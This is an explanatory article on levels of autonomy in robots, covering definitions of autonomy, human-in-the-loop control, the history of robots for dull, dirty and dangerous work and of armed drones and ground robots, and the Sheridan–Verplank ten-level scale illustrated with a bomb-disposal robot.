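# Levels of autonomy in robots, from dull and dangerous work to lethal decisions

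## What autonomy means in a robot

Robots differ in how much they do without a person. A level of autonomy is a grade for how a person and a machine divide a task. Engineers wrote the first scales of this kind for machines that took over dull, dirty or dangerous work, and similar scales now cover cars, surgical robots and weapons whose decisions can kill. All of them depend on the word "autonomy", which people use loosely. An "autonomous robot" can mean anything from a vacuum cleaner that finds its way round the furniture to the killer in the *Terminator* films.

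### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot works in a cycle. Its sensors measure its surroundings and its own state, producing data such as a camera image, the distance to a wall or the angle of a joint. A computer uses these measurements to estimate the situation and select a movement. Motors carry out the movement, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg, turns and drives on has completed one cycle. Saying that a robot "decides" means only that its program selects one action where it could have selected another, and doesn't imply that the robot thinks.

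The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the same idea in its robotics vocabulary. ISO (2021) defined a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy in moving about, handling things or positioning them. It defined autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". In a note, ISO added that one can judge the degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from people. A robot can rate differently on these two criteria, since it may act independently but make bad decisions.

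In teleoperation, a remote operator watches pictures from the machine's cameras and chooses each movement, which the motors then carry out. The draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), defines teleoperation as real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site, and its examples include bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery. Both editions class a "teleoperated remote manipulator" as a robotic device rather than a robot, so a strict reader could say that a bomb-disposal machine with no automatic functions is not a robot, although people ordinarily call it one.

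Many machines combine the two arrangements. The ISO draft calls this semi-autonomous mode, in which the operator and the program give commands at the same time and either can override the other. For example, the operator may steer against the program, or the program may override the operator to avoid a collision.

How the operator and robot divide a task affects how well it gets done. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared three ways of running a two-armed building robot. When the work required coordinating both arms, operators using pure teleoperation rarely succeeded. They did better, and worked faster, when they identified the target and made the coarse movements while the robot handled the precise work. A fully automatic mode with fixed rules did best, but the tests took place in a calibrated laboratory under preset conditions, where one would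 expect fixed rules to do well.

### Function, supervision and complexity

In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) traced much of the confusion about autonomy to people using the word for three different ideas: the function a machine performs, its relation to the person in charge of it, and its complexity.

In engineering, autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a given function without a person directing it at that moment. The function has to be specified because a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. A driverless car, for example, steers and brakes by itself while a person still chooses where it goes.

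*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) similarly divides an attack into steps that a person or machine must carry out: finding possible targets, tracking and identifying them, ranking them, selecting one, aiming, timing the shot, steering the weapon to the target and detonating it. Machines have done some of this since at least the Second World War, when homing torpedoes came into use. The dispute over autonomous weapons is mostly about selecting the target and attacking it, and the legal definitions are based on those functions.

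Scharre's comparison of a mine with a toaster shows how much a device's danger depends on its function. Both use simple mechanical switches, and once someone has set them, both can complete their action without further human involvement. But the mine can kill whoever triggers it. A device therefore needs no intelligence to act unsupervised, and whether it does so is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

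Engineers often describe a machine's complexity by calling it "automatic" if it gives simple mechanical responses, like a tripwire or an old thermostat, and "automated" if it is a more elaborate system that follows rules. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody could predict by reading the code. Scharre conceded that no clear boundaries separate these terms. In 2015 he classed self-driving cars as rule-following systems, which fits them less well now that they rely heavily on machine learning. A more complex machine does not necessarily do more by itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but needed a person to move its pieces.

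Because the three ideas vary independently, Scharre dismissed "full autonomy" as meaningless and declined to draw another chart of levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already dropped levels from its own account of autonomy. This objection is serious for any scale that grades a whole machine with one number. It is weaker against a scale that covers a single function, such as driving, and ISO's restriction to "a particular application" partly addresses it.

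Researchers, like everyone else, use the word "autonomy" loosely. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers that used the term in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them it served only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those the definition concerned how little a human operator took part. Loose usage can make results seem contradictory. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, and another found that they trust it less. Kim and colleagues think both may be right, because the first study seems to have varied how often a person intervened, while the second seems to have varied the robot's apparent mental abilities.

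### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the relation between person and machine by where the person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a **human in the loop**, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. For example, a phone may download an update and then wait for its owner to press "install". With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to brake. With a **human out of the loop**, the machine acts and no person can approve or stop the individual action. An airbag, for example, inflates before the driver could intervene. Writers on weapons often call the three arrangements semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous.

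These terms also apply to one function at a time. A driver may steer by hand while supervising the cruise control and relying on an airbag that works without supervision.

A person's role can also change during a task. *Hector UI* (2025) describes control software for rescue and inspection robots. In its supervisory mode, the robot carries out a mission by itself while the operator monitors the planned path and the list of tasks. The operator can pause or stop the mission at any time, but must halt it before making a change that the software does not directly support. When the robot's sensors detect what may be a victim, the software can prompt the operator to confirm it, which moves the operator from on the loop to in the loop for that one judgement.

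Kim and colleagues argue that a machine can gain control without a person losing it. A teleoperated robot stands idle without its operator, and a robot vacuum cleaner needs no operator while it cleans. Both cases are consistent with a fixed amount of control divided between person and machine. But the drones in a swarm may do a great deal for themselves while their operator is also fully occupied.

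### Autonomy in the moral sense

The word "autonomy" is older than its use in engineering. It joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous person freely follows the moral law rather than simply obeying outside commands or passing desires. Discussing work that Johnson and Noorman published in 2014, Tollon distinguishes this moral sense, which underlies many accounts of human responsibility, from the engineering sense, in which a system merely acts without substantive human control. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineering sense, so people don't hold it morally responsible for breaking a vase.

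The two senses are easier to confuse when the robot is a weapon, and the confusion matters more. In a lecture at Oxford, *The Ontology of Autonomy for Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Roff asked whether such a weapon's autonomy is a technical capability or something closer to free will. She described the weapon as both an object and an agent. It is an agent in the computer science sense because it can plan and choose between actions, but it is not a moral agent with rights and duties.

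Roff then set aside the Greek idea of self-government, since no machine belongs to a community that makes its own laws. She preferred another Greek notion, the power to act on delegated authority. She illustrated it with a power of attorney she gave her husband while she was in Oxford, which authorised him only to sign the papers for a house they were buying. The arrangement worked because he was the kind of being who can hold such authority. A weapon that selects its own targets would need to hold a delegated moral right to use force, and Roff argued that it lacks the faculties to do so. She made a possible exception for narrow defensive systems that only respond to incoming fire, where in her view someone else selected the targets beforehand.

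One can dispute the word "delegated" in this argument. Perhaps the commander who launches the weapon keeps the authority throughout, and the machine only carries out the attack, as a simpler munition does. The question would then be how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will do, and asking it would require only the engineering sense of autonomy.

In the lecture, Roff allowed that a future machine with much richer faculties might become a moral agent with rights of its own. Her later essay, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ruled this out. She argued that an AI system learns from facts about how the world is and, following David Hume, that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. That argument seems too quick, because people also learn from experience and we still consider them moral agents. The essay is more persuasive on why people keep confusing the two senses of autonomy.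 If autonomy means only acting without an operator, it also covers ordinary automation, so writers who want to distinguish the two add reasoning, understanding and intelligence to the definition. This makes the machine sound like a person. Even if a future machine could be a moral agent, a high level of autonomy in the engineering sense does not justify shifting blame from the people who built and used a machine to the machine itself.

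### A bomb-disposal robot, a driverless taxi and a loitering munition

A bomb-disposal robot is a small vehicle with a jointed arm, which a technician controls from a safe distance. AeroVironment's *tEODorEVO Datasheet* (2025) describes a current model with a six-axis arm and a display that shows the operator four video feeds. The robot can change its own tools and run stored sequences of arm movements. The technician decides nearly everything else, including where to drive, what the suspicious object is, and what to do about it. Some designs let the robot do a little more on its own. Carnegie Mellon University developed an add-on with a "click and go" function, in which the operator picks a destination and the robot drives itself there.

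In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and the software decides when to change lanes, how fast to go and when to give way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), people working remotely for the American company answer specific requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. In February 2026 the company had about 70 of these assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43, which is too few to drive the whole fleet remotely.

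How much the taxis depend on remote staff is harder to establish. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that seven companies all refused to disclose how often their staff step in. It also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant that its software was free to reject. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, regards such assistants as drivers "in a very real sense", though not as full teleoperators. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation.

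A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area and dives on a target that it or an operator has found. Writers most often cite the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. Scharre explained in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* that the person who launches a Harpy picks a general area where enemy radars are believed to be, without knowing which radar it will attack. The Harpy searches that area and dives into a radar that meets its programmed criteria. With an ordinary homing missile, a person selects a particular target or group of targets and the missile steers itself there. Scharre noted that the seekers in the two weapons may work in the same way. The Harpy flies for longer and probably has a wider field of view, but he saw the main difference as what the person has decided at launch. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator, who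 chooses the target.

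## From dull, dirty and dangerous work to carrying weapons

Engineers have used the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" for more than forty years to describe the work they want robots to take over. The American military adopted it to explain why it wanted aircraft without pilots. Armies and police forces later put weapons on several of the machines they had bought for such work, while people still controlled the machines remotely.

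### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known uses of the phrase are about factories. Friedrich's *TIME* cover story *The Robot Revolution* (1980) warned that robots could do pleasant jobs as well as "the dull and dirty ones". Roberts's *The Robotics Revolution* (1982), a report on a Detroit robot trade show for *Mechanix Illustrated*, predicted that robots would do "the dirty, dull, dangerous and difficult work". It also mentioned "3-D jobs" (dirty, dangerous or difficult) and added dull and dehumanizing jobs as an afterthought. The Los Angeles Times' *You Could Be Replaced by Smarter, Cheaper Robot* (1985) used "dirty, dangerous and boring jobs". The wording was evidently not yet fixed. None of these writers presented it as new, so older examples probably exist.

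Companies also wanted to cut costs. Friedrich calculated that a firm could buy and run a typical robot for $4.80 an hour, while a worker often cost $15 to $20. Some workers doubted that the robots would stop at the worst jobs. Larry Jones, who worked in a Chrysler metal shop, had heard that robots would do only the boring jobs, but he told Friedrich that "in an auto plant, all the jobs are boring jobs".

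The phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" was already common by the time it reached American military planning. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) described certain missions as "commonly categorized" under the three words and gave an example of each. The dull work was guard duty, where one hovering aircraft with several sensors could watch as much ground as ten human sentries. The dirty work was scouting an area after a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, and the dangerous work was attacking enemy air defences. The planners were less sure that pilotless aircraft would save money, because the control equipment on the ground cost about as much as the cockpit it replaced.

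Four years later, the same office tried to support the saying with examples from history. For dull work, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) cited the B-2 bomber crews who flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia during the Kosovo war of 1999. Even with a third pilot aboard, fatigue was their commanders' main worry. By contrast, crews in the United States flew the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, over Afghanistan and Iraq in four-hour shifts while the aircraft stayed up all day.

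The example of dangerous work was reconnaissance. One American reconnaissance group lost a quarter of its pilots in North Africa during the Second World War, compared with 5 percent of bomber crews over Germany. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and the United States stopped sending crewed reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory. Between 1965 and 1971 the United States lost seven pilotless aircraft over China, and hardly anyone noticed.

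The example of dirty work is the oddest of the three, because people replaced the robots. From 1946 to 1948 the Air Force and the Navy flew pilotless planes into the clouds from nuclear tests to collect radioactive samples. Then the Air Force decided that the risk to crews was "manageable" and sent pilots in 60-pound lead suits instead. The work was just as dirty as before, but the Air Force was now willing to accept more risk to its pilots. Some of them died because the suits trapped them after a crash, and others died from the long-term effects of radiation.

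### What the early robots decided for themselves

General Motors installed the first assembly-line robot, a Unimate, at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. It unloaded a die-casting press, a machine that forms parts from molten metal, according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The trade magazine *Assembly* describes a 4,000-pound arm that stacked the hot castings by following step-by-step commands on a magnetic drum. The Unimate worked without anyone directing its movements, but it decided almost nothing because a programmer had fixed the steps beforehand.

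Factory robots had not changed much twenty years later. Almost all the machines Roberts saw in Detroit were "blindly following a stored sequence of steps". He wrote that a robot assembling car alternators would carry on and "assemble air" if someone took away the parts. Friedrich found an exception near Turin, where a two-armed robot called the Pragma could make a very small decision. It could detect a slightly defective gasket, throw it aside and pick up another.

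Friedrich also described a robot for nuclear work that was about to enter service at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. When a technician pressed a button marked "request transfer", a pair of claws behind ten inches of concrete picked up a container of plutonium powder and lifted it into a furnace. Men in protective suits had been doing this job. The technician decided when to make a transfer, and the machine carried it out.

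Undersea robots left more to the operator. People steered the US Navy's Cable-controlled Underwater Recovery Vehicle (CURV) through its cable, and in 1966 it helped to recover a hydrogen bomb that the United States had lost off the Spanish coast. Everett (2016) reports in *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group* that in 1973 a later model attached a line to a small submarine stranded on the seabed off Ireland, so that rescuers could pull its two crew members to safety. Research on controlling undersea machines later produced the best-known scale of autonomy, which has ten steps.

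Bomb-disposal robots worked much the same way on land. The British Army started using one in Northern Ireland in 1972, and called it Wheelbarrow because its inventor had built it on the chassis of a powered garden barrow. Decades later, technicians still drove these robots. Everett's inventory of a Navy robotics group in January 2016 lists its portable bomb-disposal models, including the PackBot and the Talon, as teleoperated, and separately lists the vehicles the group was trying to make autonomous.

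The most dangerous of these jobs went to the least autonomous machines. When a job may kill or poison the person doing it, a robot controlled by cable or radio is enough to keep that person at a safe distance. But someone who has to steer a robot through eight hours of sentry duty is still as bored as the sentry was, although safer. So of the three words, only "dull" is a reason to want a machine that works without an operator's constant attention.

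### Whether the work is really unwanted

Researchers have seldom examined the phrase they rely on. For *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) collected 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that mentioned the three words. Only 25 (2.7 percent) defined any of them, and 80 (8.7 percent) named a specific job as an example, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. Others gave examples as broad as "space exploration" or "home care", which don't explain what is dull, dirty or dangerous about the work.

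The few definitions that Nakajima and colleagues found mostly come from writing about drones and other military machines. One from 2000 defines dull missions as flights too long for a pilot to endure, and dirty ones as flights where the risk of chemical or biological contamination is too high to send a crew. Another, from 2009, equates "dull" with shortcomings in human attention and endurance, so the word describes the worker's limits as much as the work itself.

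Social scientists use the words differently. In their research, as Nakajima and colleagues summarise it, dangerous work causes injury or a risk of harm, and dull work is repetitive and gives workers little freedom in how they do it. Dirty work carries a stigma, which may come from contact with rubbish or death, from serving others, or from doing something that people consider immoral. By this definition, debt collection is dirty work even though it isn't physically dirty.

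This research also supports an objection to the whole justification, namely that outsiders are poor judges of which work people want to lose. In a 2025 paper on arguments for automation, which Nakajima and colleagues discuss, Riek and Irani call it a myth that nobody wants dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. An ethnographic study in India found that some women valued walking miles to collect firewood as time with friends, though the task looks like drudgery. Studies of rubbish collectors and truck drivers found that many took pride in their work even though they knew others looked down on it. Engineers who never ask the people doing a job may automate the part those people like.

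Nakajima and colleagues accept most of this but want to keep the phrase, because roboticists use it so widely that it makes a convenient starting point. They propose a worksheet that anyone planning to automate a job would use to collect injury figures, evidence of stigma, and data on repetition and freedom at work, alongside the workers' own views, good and bad.

They tried the worksheet on American refuse collectors. The job is dangerous, with a rate of injury and illness 3.6 times the national average. It is also repetitive, and only 39 percent of the collectors said they were free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals. Yet collectors enjoyed the variety of the work and the company of their crew. A truck with a mechanical arm would prevent many back injuries, but it needs only a driver, who sits alone in the cab with a joystick. The worksheet can't determine whether that is a good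 exchange, but it makes the loss visible to the truck's designers.

The worksheet seems a fair reply to the charge that engineers guess, provided they fill it in. Nakajima and colleagues concede that such tools often go unused because they take effort to adapt, and they are building a database to reduce that work. The worksheet is less suited to soldiers and military pilots, the two jobs that came up most often in their survey. Its questions are about the person doing the job, but these jobs may also involve harming other people.

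### Arming the machines

The Predator started as a reconnaissance aircraft and flew surveillance missions over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq for several years before the Air Force showed in 2001 that it could launch Hellfires, small guided missiles designed to destroy tanks. The Air Force then changed the aircraft's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1 because it now had more than one mission. *Pentagon Plans Heavy Investment in UAV Development*, an article from the American military's news service, DVIDS, credits a Predator with killing one of al Qaeda's leading figures in Afghanistan. A crew still flew the aircraft by remote control, found the target on video and fired the missile. The missile then steered itself towards a laser spot that the crew kept on the target.

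Unmanned machines multiplied over the next decade. The Pentagon had about 90 unmanned aircraft in the field in 2001 and planned to have 290 by 2010. In *The Unmanned Mission*, published in February 2010, Singer counted more than 7,000 in use over Iraq and Afghanistan, many of them small enough to launch by hand, and more than 12,000 robots on the ground. Singer also wrote that the force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no armed drones. That is hard to reconcile with Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*, which reports that a Predator drone fired an air-to-air missile at a MiG-25 fighter over Iraq in December 2002.

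The first attempt to arm a ground robot went badly. SWORDS was a Talon bomb-disposal robot fitted with a remotely controlled gun mount by its manufacturer, Foster-Miller. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq, where they never fired a shot, and had withdrawn them from use by April 2008. An essay that year in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, reconstructed the events from press reports. An Army official had told a conference that the gun once "started moving when it was not intended to move", and headlines about a robot rebellion followed. Foster-Miller denied that anything like this had happened in Iraq. It admitted to three minor faults during development, reportedly a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating.

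The radio link looks like a more serious problem than any of those. At one stage SWORDS sometimes took as long as eight seconds to respond to a command. The engineers changed it to ignore any order that did not arrive immediately, and added a switch that shut the robot down. Neither the Army nor the company ever fully explained the withdrawal, so the radio is only a possible cause. But every fault on the list involved the robot failing to do what its operator wanted, not choosing a target itself.

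American police also came to use a robot as a weapon, but with less preparation. On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. This was apparently the first time that police in the United States had killed someone with a robot. The robot was of a type designed to save people from explosions, and using it as a weapon required no new software. The officers themselves chose the target, the robot's route and when to detonate the explosive.

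San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether its police could kill with robots. A California law required the city to approve a policy for its police force's military-style equipment, which included robots. In November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let the police kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and other options were not enough. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosives, as the Dallas police had. A week later, after protests, the board barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. Both sides assumed that an officer would control the robot throughout. They disagreed about whether the police should have a lethal robot at all, and a scale of autonomy is irrelevant to that question.

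Ukraine has since fielded armed ground robots, an effort the US Army gave up in Iraq. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, reported that armed Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days in a row in late 2025. Soldiers controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours, and Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare. The claim calls for some caution because it is second-hand, it comes from an army with good reason to promote its robots, and the number of days doesn't show how hard the Russians tried to take the positions. Even a more modest version of the claim would go well beyond what SWORDS did.

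In all of these cases, the machine's purpose changed but the way it was controlled did not. The Predator would get much the same grade before and after 2001 on any scale of how much it flies or selects targets by itself, and so would a Talon with and without a gun. The Unimate, which was not designed to hurt anyone, ran with far less human involvement than the robot that killed the Dallas gunman, so knowing that a weapon is a robot is not enough to know who chose the target.

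Some recent weapons combine a lethal purpose with a high level of autonomy, including a few drones that now choose their own targets. Combining the two was a further step, which armies took for reasons of their own.

### Why armies wanted more autonomy

Jamming was the first of these reasons to become obvious. Insurgents in Iraq set off roadside bombs by radio, so American troops jammed radio signals around their convoys and patrols, which also interfered with their own robots. According to Strange Horizons, the Army largely scrapped an earlier bomb-disposal robot, the Vanguard, because it couldn't work in those conditions. When the Department of Homeland Security tested 14 robots for search and rescue in 2007, ten suffered radio interference with "serious-to-catastrophic" effects. The magazine predicted that this would push armies towards machines that needed no radio link.

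That prediction was reasonable, although autonomy is only one way to get around jamming, and a cable is another. In 2006 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a bomb-disposal robot that ran on a long cable, as CURV had forty years earlier, and both sides in Ukraine now fly drones that trail optical fibre. A robot that loses its signal may only need to navigate by itself, which is a much smaller step than choosing whom to attack. According to The Cipher Brief, most systems in Ukraine still have an operator who approves or supervises attacks, and the automation mainly handles navigation through jamming, avoiding collisions and steering onto the target in the last part of a flight.

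Remote control also fails to protect operators if the enemy can find them. Since 2024 a Russian unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get the operators off the battlefield. In the near term he plans to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and he eventually aims for full autonomy. The near-term plan is still teleoperation, and the greater distance makes the communication link more important, which leaves Ukraine more exposed to jamming.

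Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Fedorov has disclosed that 200,000 Ukrainian troops are absent without leave and that two million men are avoiding mobilisation. Front-line units commonly have 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have, and some have 30 percent. A teleoperated robot does little by itself to relieve the shortage. Its operator is safer but still occupied for as long as it is working, and someone has to reload it. An army needs fewer soldiers only when one person can look after several machines, as Waymo's remote staff do with its taxis, which requires the machines to do most of the work alone. The Pentagon's planners made the same argument in 2001, when they described a single aircraft doing the work of ten sentries.

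Of these pressures, speed is the hardest to meet without autonomy. A person can't approve every interception when dozens of drones arrive at once, so Ukraine's Octopus interceptor works without approval for each one. Software can also identify targets on the ground faster than people can consider them. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still check these before anyone attacks, but checking them all one after another, day and night, would leave about 50 seconds for each.

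One of the definitions of "dangerous" that Nakajima and colleagues collected already included speed. In a 2015 paper, de Boisboissel argued that armies must automate certain actions so that they can "handle a target before it deals with us". Danger had earlier been a reason to move soldiers away from bombs, and it was now used to justify letting a machine react before a soldier could.

### Whose safety counted

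The original justification was the safety of whoever would otherwise do the job. In factories, this meant protecting workers from physical harm, but not from losing their wages, which union officials quoted by Friedrich expected to happen. In the military plans, it meant protecting the aircraft's crew and, to some extent, the government that would have to answer for losing them. This part of the argument did not consider the people underneath the aircraft. The 2005 roadmap listed "lower political and human cost if the mission is lost" among the advantages of pilotless aircraft. It also said they could pursue terrorists without offering "a high value target or a potential captive".

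Some people in the industry thought that armed robots would make the other side safer too. Joe Dyer, who ran the military division of the robot maker iRobot, said, "A robot can shoot second." A soldier who sees a man reaching into his coat may fire out of fear, but an operator a mile away can wait to see what the man takes out, because only a machine is at risk.

This argument rightly shows that remote control makes restraint easier, but an army or a police force must still choose restraint. The Dallas police chief defended the use of the robot by saying that the alternatives would have put his officers in grave danger. If the officers were safe enough behind cover to rig up a robot, they may also have been safe enough to keep waiting. But a man who was still armed had just killed five of their colleagues, and many people would say that they had waited long enough. Either way, the police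 used the robot to kill him, an option they would not otherwise have had.

Distance may also make it easier to decide to use force. After the U-2 incident, the United States gave up crewed flights over the Soviet Union, but it kept sending pilotless aircraft over China even as it lost one after another. The danger to pilots had limited what the government was willing to do, and pilotless aircraft removed that limit. Those flights only took photographs, but the same reasoning applies to aircraft that carry missiles. One case can't show how often governments act on that reasoning.

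The argument from safety covers the most people when the weapon is defensive. The Cipher Brief's article contends that during a mass drone attack, more soldiers and civilians might die if a person had to approve every interception than if a supervised machine fired by itself under set rules. Such a machine protects people who have no part in operating it, and its target is usually another machine. An armed robot holding a trench protects the soldiers who would otherwise have been there. Its safety for a wounded enemy or an approaching civilian depends on what its operator can see through the camera and how long the operator has to decide.

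## The ten-step scale of who decides

The ten-step scale grades who decides on an action, the person or the computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* while working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Office of Naval Research sponsored their work, according to a report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center. The scale fills about two pages of the 188-page study, which is mostly about vehicles, mechanical arms, sensors and their operators.

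### Remote work over a poor link

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an undersea robot without a cable has to communicate by sound. Sound carries little data and travels through water at only about 1,500 metres per second. A picture from a robot three kilometres away is therefore two seconds old when it reaches the operator, and the operator's correction takes two more seconds to arrive. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* described manual control in these conditions as "practically impossible" without help. It proposed drawing a prediction of the vehicle's movement over the slow video or sonar picture, and in simulations this gave good control. Until then, vehicles without a cable could do little more than follow a simple preset course or home in on a target.

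Delay makes it hard to control a machine remotely. Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that laboratory experiments had revealed the problem by 1965, and that the early lunar robot Surveyor demonstrated it on a real mission. An operator can cope by making a small movement and waiting to see the result before making another, but this is slow. Supervisory control offered a way around the delay. The operator sends the machine a goal and some limits, a computer on the machine runs the fast cycle of sensing and moving, and the operator reads the reports and steps in when necessary. Sheridan noted that this helps even without a delay, because the machine can react faster than a distant person to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

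In the same laboratory, T. L. Brooks was developing a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt and determine when it was off. The operator chose a nut, placed the arm on it and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and gave it another half turn. When the nut came free, the arm dropped it in a box and returned control to the operator.

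In the 1970s, people commonly described machines as either "automated" or "not automated", which makes little sense for such an arm. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had proposed their levels to counter this habit.

### The ten levels

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | Finds the options, chooses one and hands it over |
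| 2 | Helps by listing the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Helps to list the options and recommends one | Chooses that one or another |
| 4 | Selects one action | Does it or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and goes ahead. **From here on, the machine acts unless someone stops it.** | Can stop it beforehand |
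| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report. **From here on, the machine no longer has to inform anyone.** | Learns whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | Nothing |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on the loop. From level 7 up, the human is out of the loop for a given action but may still be able to change what the machine does next.

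The wording has changed over the years, most importantly at level 6. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the original, in which the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The version in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, instead allows "a restricted time for human veto". The 2014 list also has only nine steps, because it omits the step in which the computer chooses what to report, so anyone who cites "level 9" needs to state which version they mean.

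### Approaching a suspect package

Suppose someone has left a rucksack against the wall of a railway station, and a bomb-disposal robot is 60 metres away. The robot can drive straight across the hall or take a longer route along the wall. A thin wire, barely visible on camera, lies across the short route.

At level 1 the technician studies the video, has to spot the wire without help, and enters a route, which the robot then follows. Only the risk of detonation limits how long the technician can take. If the technician does nothing, the robot stays where it is. Most bomb-disposal robots today are at this level or slightly below it, since the technician also steers them the whole way.

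At level 4 the technician sees a single route, the short one, drawn over the camera picture. The technician can drive along it or ignore it and go round by the wall. The robot still stays where it is if the technician does nothing, but a technician who sees only one route may not look for another. The robot also needs more equipment, because a computer can't propose a route without measuring the robot's surroundings. Spelt and Jones automated parts of the work of the Andros, a remotely controlled robot used by police and armed forces, and reported that this meant adding computing power and a variety of sensors.

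Level 5 adds a button marked "go". The technician sees the same route and still has no deadline, and the robot doesn't move until the technician presses the button. One press now sends it the whole way, which saves effort but makes it easier to approve the route without noticing the wire.

At level 6, the robot sets off across the hall unless the technician presses the "stop" button before a ten-second countdown ends.

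At level 7 the robot takes the short route and tells the technician afterwards. If the wire was harmless, the technician gets a message that the robot has reached the rucksack. The technician had no time to object, so silence made no difference. At level 10 the computer decides whether to investigate the rucksack and whether to tell anyone. The technician may be looking at a blank screen, unable to tell whether the robot is parked or halfway across the hall.

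### From approval to veto

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, since both show a proposed action that a person can accept or refuse, but they differ in what the robot does when no answer comes. At level 5 it stands still until someone approves, while at level 6 it drives off unless someone vetoes the action. The technician may not answer because they are talking to a police officer, looking at another screen or still trying to understand the picture, or because the radio link has failed. If the technician misses one prompt in twenty, one movement in twenty starts late at level 5, whereas at level 6 that movement goes ahead although nobody has checked it, and the robot's log may look just as it would if the technician had considered the route and agreed.

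A veto is of little use if the person doesn't have time to use it. The message has to reach the person, who must notice it, understand it and decide, and then the order to stop has to travel back. If this takes longer than the countdown, a machine designed for level 6 effectively operates at level 7. With the eight-second lag that the armed robot SWORDS once had, a ten-second countdown could have left its operator two seconds to think. Sheridan asked whether air traffic controllers who rely on software to spot possible collisions would have time to drop any unrelated task they might be doing, take in the situation, make a decision and contact the aircraft. Experimenters have since measured how well people manage with short veto times.

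Requiring approval isn't always safer. It makes sense for the rucksack, because waiting does no harm unless the bomb has a timer. But against a mass drone attack, waiting may be more dangerous than acting without approval. The designer has to judge whether a wrong action or a missed one would be worse, and set the default accordingly.

### What one number leaves out

The levels are in order, but the steps between them are not equal. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds a recommendation, while going from 5 to 6 means the robot no longer waits for approval and acts unless a human stops it. Averaging levels therefore makes no sense. If a robot steers at level 8 and fires its gun at level 4, calling it a level 6 robot would be wrong about both the steering and the gun.

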